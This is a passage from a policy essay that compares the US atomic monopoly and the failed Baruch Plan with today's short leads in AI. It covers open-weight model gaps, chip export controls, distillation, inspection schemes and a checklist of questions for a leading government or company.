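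Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They think Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see any proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. In their view, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If they are right, an agreement on AI may be easier to reach after the leading country has lost its advantage.

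*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also relies on mutual vulnerability. According to Hatz, it adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would have to expect rivals to attack the infrastructure it needed, which might deter it from trying.

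Neither side could sabotage the other's program in 1946, since Stalin could not reach Oak Ridge and the Americans did not know where the Soviet targets were. Large data centers are easier to find than Soviet reactors were, but a saboteur also has to know when to strike. Radioactive debris revealed the first Soviet test, but Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expresses doubt that anything similar will reveal the first superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their scheme deterrence, but making a rival stop training a system it has already begun is compellence, which has a much worse record than deterrence.

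The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI prefers the offer to the threat. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, says it has ten member nongovernmental organizations and more than forty advisers, and runs on $7,500 a month. It is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump to lead a push for a treaty together with Xi Jinping. He lists several well-known people outside the coalition who have cited the Baruch Plan as a model, including Bostrom and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

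Guerreschi considers Trump the critical variable because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. But Stalin also publicly called strict international control necessary in October 1946, while his scientists kept working on the bomb. We can't infer from a government's general support for control which inspectors it will admit. The coalition's name is also an odd choice for a campaign that needs Chinese agreement, because the plan it refers to let the leading country keep its weapons until the end.

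*Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, another campaign group, infers from the plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty. It suggests building trust first, through measures such as shared technical standards and outside audits of AI systems. It cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the superpowers checked on each other from a distance and relied less on inspectors. This is a more practical lesson, but the article underestimates the problem when it calls the loss of sovereignty "largely symbolic", since the plan would have required Stalin to accept foreign managers in his factories and show the Americans where his uranium was.

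### How long the lead lasts

The American monopoly lasted four years. Public estimates of leads in AI are in months, and they mostly compare closed models with open ones. Companies keep closed models private and sell access to them. For open models, they publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight models as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had its weights released on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because the count rises daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

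The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

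Other measurements differ somewhat. The British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open-weight models on cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI reported an average gap in general ability of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

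These figures compare released models, so none of them measures the American lead over China. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could be true of Chinese companies as well as American ones. The figures also do not measure military power, because a model's score does not show whether an army or an intelligence agency can use it. Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

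Even with these caveats, the contrast with the 1940s is large. Baruch gave his speech about ten months after Hiroshima, the UNAEC voted after almost 17 months, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb after almost 49. The last two columns of the table show how quickly a leader in AI would have to act to use no larger a share of a shorter lead than the US did.

| Event | Months after Hiroshima | Share of the time to the Soviet test | Same share of 93 days | Same share of 6.5 months |
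|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's speech | 10.3 | 21% | 20 days | 6 weeks |
| UNAEC vote | 16.8 | 34% | 32 days | 10 weeks |
| Soviet test | 48.8 | 100% | 93 days | 6.5 months |

A government working at the pace of 1945 and 1946 would take about ten months to make an offer. A three-month lead would have ended about seven months before the offer, and a lead of six to seven months would have ended three to four months before it. Carrying out an agreement could take much longer. Groves wanted at least five years for the stages of atomic control, about twenty times Raschka's three-month gap.

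The obvious remedy is to draft the terms of an international agreement before anyone has a lead. A 1944 proposal by Bush and Conant gave the United States that chance, but it never reached Roosevelt. A leader in AI would have even less excuse for waiting, since people have been discussing such agreements for years.

The comparison has one serious flaw. The atomic monopoly ended on a single day because it depended only on whether a second country had the bomb. A lead in AI can continue after a rival reaches the leader's old level, as long as the leader keeps improving. Several of the main open-weight models that Raschka charted from 2024 on came out two to six months behind, so the gap has lasted much longer than six months.

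A short catch-up time is therefore most dangerous to the leader's plans if AI has a threshold like the bomb, meaning a capability that could decide a conflict by itself. The leader would then have only those months to act alone. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, whereas more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. If AI has no such point, a leader could keep a small advantage for years and negotiate throughout. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, so a permanent small lead is not necessarily safe.

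### The two technologies compared

| | Atomic monopoly | Lead in AI, late 2026 | Effect on a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Four years | About three to seven months between released models | Harder |
| Visibility | A test leaves radioactive debris | Scores for released models, no clear signal for others | Harder |
| Time to usable force | Years to build an arsenal | Short for hacking, probably long for most other uses | Mixed |
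| What a rival can copy | Designs, but not ore or factories | Published weights and model outputs, but not chips | Mostly harder |
| Owner | The American government | Several competing companies | Harder |
| What inspectors could check | Mines, reactors and plants | Chips and data centers, but not easily what they are doing | Mostly harder |
| What the leader could give up | Bombs, plants and secrets | Chips, access to models, a pause in training | Somewhat easier |

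A settlement is harder to reach when governments cannot see each other's progress in AI, because each needs to know what it is giving up and what it is getting. Modern War Institute points out that some senior Americans did not want to believe in the Soviet bomb even when they had radioactive debris from the test. Officials would find it much easier to dismiss ambiguous signs of a breakthrough in AI. Uncertainty may also restrain the leading country from attacking, since it would have to act on suspicion alone.

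AI can quickly become a weapon in cybersecurity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. So a model months behind the leaders can already do damage. Other uses are likely to take longer. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar cited by Modern War Institute, finds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. A leader might therefore use a three-month lead to break into computer networks, but could hardly transform its army or its industry in that time.

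Even with stolen designs, the Soviets had to build mines and factories, and one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite estimates that their program cost more than the American one. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model. In Hatz's account, the philosopher Toby Ord sees Soviet espionage as a warning to AI developers who plan to put off safety work until just before they have a very powerful system. He expects that even with secrecy as strict as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind, leaving the developers hardly any time for that work. Easy copying does help diplomacy in one way, because a leader gives up less by sharing what its rival will soon have anyway.

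Ownership may be the largest obstacle. Truman could have stopped bomb production with an order, and nobody else in the country could make a bomb. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the American state owned the Manhattan Project but is only a "tenant" in AI. AI companies also compete with each other. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch's cybersecurity index. If either had offered to stop, the other would have been in the lead.

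In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) likens the power of AI company heads to release models that others might misuse to the American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, but criticizes much of the other nuclear language in AI policy, such as a congressional advisory commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program". If the government took over AI development, it would at least have something to negotiate with, as Truman did.

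AI's many uses make it hard to inspect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed largely for this reason. A ban on national uranium mines was at least conceivable, but no government will ban data centers, so inspectors would again have to judge intentions.

Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear?* that AI is more physical than it looks, since it needs chips, space and electricity. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps limit how many are used together on one project. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control from Barnard and colleagues' report.

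The trade-off between transparency and security would take a different form with AI, since outsiders already know where many large data centers are. The security risk would come from letting inspectors inside, where they might learn how a company trains its models or how the armed forces use them. It would be safer if inspectors only counted chips and did not check what they were computing, but they could then miss a forbidden project.

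A leader in AI has better things to offer than Baruch had. Washington could not take back a scientific secret after disclosing it, and it would not part with its bombs until the end of the process. An AI leader can ship chips monthly, with each shipment depending on the rival's conduct since the last, so both sides could start with small risks. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz also reviews, combines broad sharing of AI's benefits with restrictions on key inputs for countries that stay out. But the rival keeps the chips it has already received, and it knows the shipments could stop after an election. A pause in training is also easy to reverse, like the halt in bomb production that Tolman considered.

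### Attempts to lengthen the lead

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's yearly additions are a seventh of the American ones and grow at that pace, they will reach today's American level in a little over two years. By this crude measure, the American lead in hardware is several times as long as the gap between released models. Chinese developers must have made up the difference with efficient methods, copying, or chips outside China.

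The American government is trying to close off the last two. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in other countries, which did not count as importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a license for such chips in data centers that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. If Moonshot loses this access completely, it expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, twice as long as now, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

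The effort to buy up the world's uranium failed because the Soviets needed only enough ore for a few bombs. A chip policy that leaves China with a tenth of the world's computing power could fail in the same way if a tenth is enough. But the ore needed for a bomb stayed about the same, whereas the computing power behind the best models keeps growing. Chips also go out of date. A shortage of chips should hurt more over time, which gives the American policy a better chance of working than Groves's effort had.

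The other target is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale" with American models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one reason among several.

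AI companies sell outputs that rivals can train on. The closest parallel from the 1940s is the Smyth Report, which the Americans published themselves. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Groves had supported its publication to justify the money he had spent and to mark the limit of what anyone could reveal, and he thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. AI companies have an even stronger motive to reveal their work, because the outputs they reveal are what they sell.

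The CIA's forecasts ignored espionage, and Washington could now make the opposite mistake by attributing most of China's progress to copying. Officials who believed this might expect China's progress to slow sharply once they stopped the copying, and be surprised again by what a rival's own engineers can do.

Any time these restrictions gain is useful only if the leader uses it. The uranium effort delayed Stalin somewhat, but Washington did not use the delay to improve its offer. Restrictions also give the rival a reason to see every later proposal as another attempt to keep it behind. However, the leader can offer to lift them in exchange for a concession, and Baruch had very little like that to offer early on.

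### Questions before an offer or a threat

A government or company that believes it is ahead could use the failures of 1945 to 1949 as a checklist.

1. What can the lead do this month? The officers who wrote Broiler in 1947 counted on at least 100 bombs when there were 13. A leader in AI should ask the people who would have to use the system, since a high score on a hacking test does not prove that anyone can get into a particular network and stay there.
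2. How would the rival catch up if it did the work its own way? Groves estimated how long the Soviets would need to repeat what American companies had done. Anyone who assumes that a Chinese model needs as many chips as an American one risks the same error.
3. What does the rival get on the day it makes its first sacrifice? Baruch wanted control of Soviet uranium long before the American bombs were to go. A leader who asks to inspect data centers could deliver chips in the same week.
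4. What happens to the rival if it refuses? In 1946 nothing happened to Stalin, who went on building his bomb. If the honest answer is still "nothing", the terms have to be good enough to accept without any pressure.
5. Can the negotiator deliver? Six weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress banned the exchange of industrial information on atomic energy. An American president today would need the AI companies as well as Congress, and a company would need its competitors.
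6. What else could the leader do with what the inspectors learn? Stalin had reason to fear that they would find targets for American bombers. If the leader's own generals would be delighted by an inspection plan, the rival will probably reject it.
7. What exactly would satisfy the threat? Byrnes joked about the bomb in London without saying what he wanted for it. "Slow down" would be nearly as useless, because neither side could tell when the other had complied.
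8. What can the rival damage in return? Any attack on the Soviet Union would have put Western Europe at risk. The leader in AI may depend on data centers that a rival could sabotage, some of them in allied countries that had no part in the decision.
9. What is the plan for the day the lead ends? Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of strategy only after the Soviet test. With a catch-up time of a few months, that plan has to exist before the offer goes out.

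A company can use only part of this list, because it cannot threaten war or sign a treaty, and its rivals include other firms in the same city. It can still ask how long its lead will last and what it would do with that time, the questions behind Ord's warning about safety work.

### The objection that one case proves little

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the monopoly is a single case and that one large shock might have changed how it ended. If Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, people might now cite the Baruch Plan as proof that those in the lead can negotiate their advantage away. The failure of the talks therefore cannot show that such offers usually fail.

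They recommend looking more at how people made decisions during the episode than at its outcome. This helps because those years contain many separate decisions and forecasts. Groves, the CIA and the British all expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, which is better evidence of a common error than one failed treaty is of a rule about treaties. But the forecasters shared assumptions and intelligence, so their forecasts are not independent cases.

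Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, finding that many writers use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike, such as finding words for a strategic problem or learning which policies would not carry over. That is fair, and the comparison of inspections is a good example because it is useful precisely where chips are unlike uranium. But this defense does not justify the predictions. Boudreaux and colleagues' claim that agreement needs mutual vulnerability is based on one technology and mostly the same two governments, and it may not hold for companies or for China.

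A better test would add cases from other technologies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best case may be aviation, which reformers tried to put under international control between 1920 and 1945. Aircraft had civilian uses, private manufacturers and obvious military value, and in those respects they resemble AI more than the bomb does.
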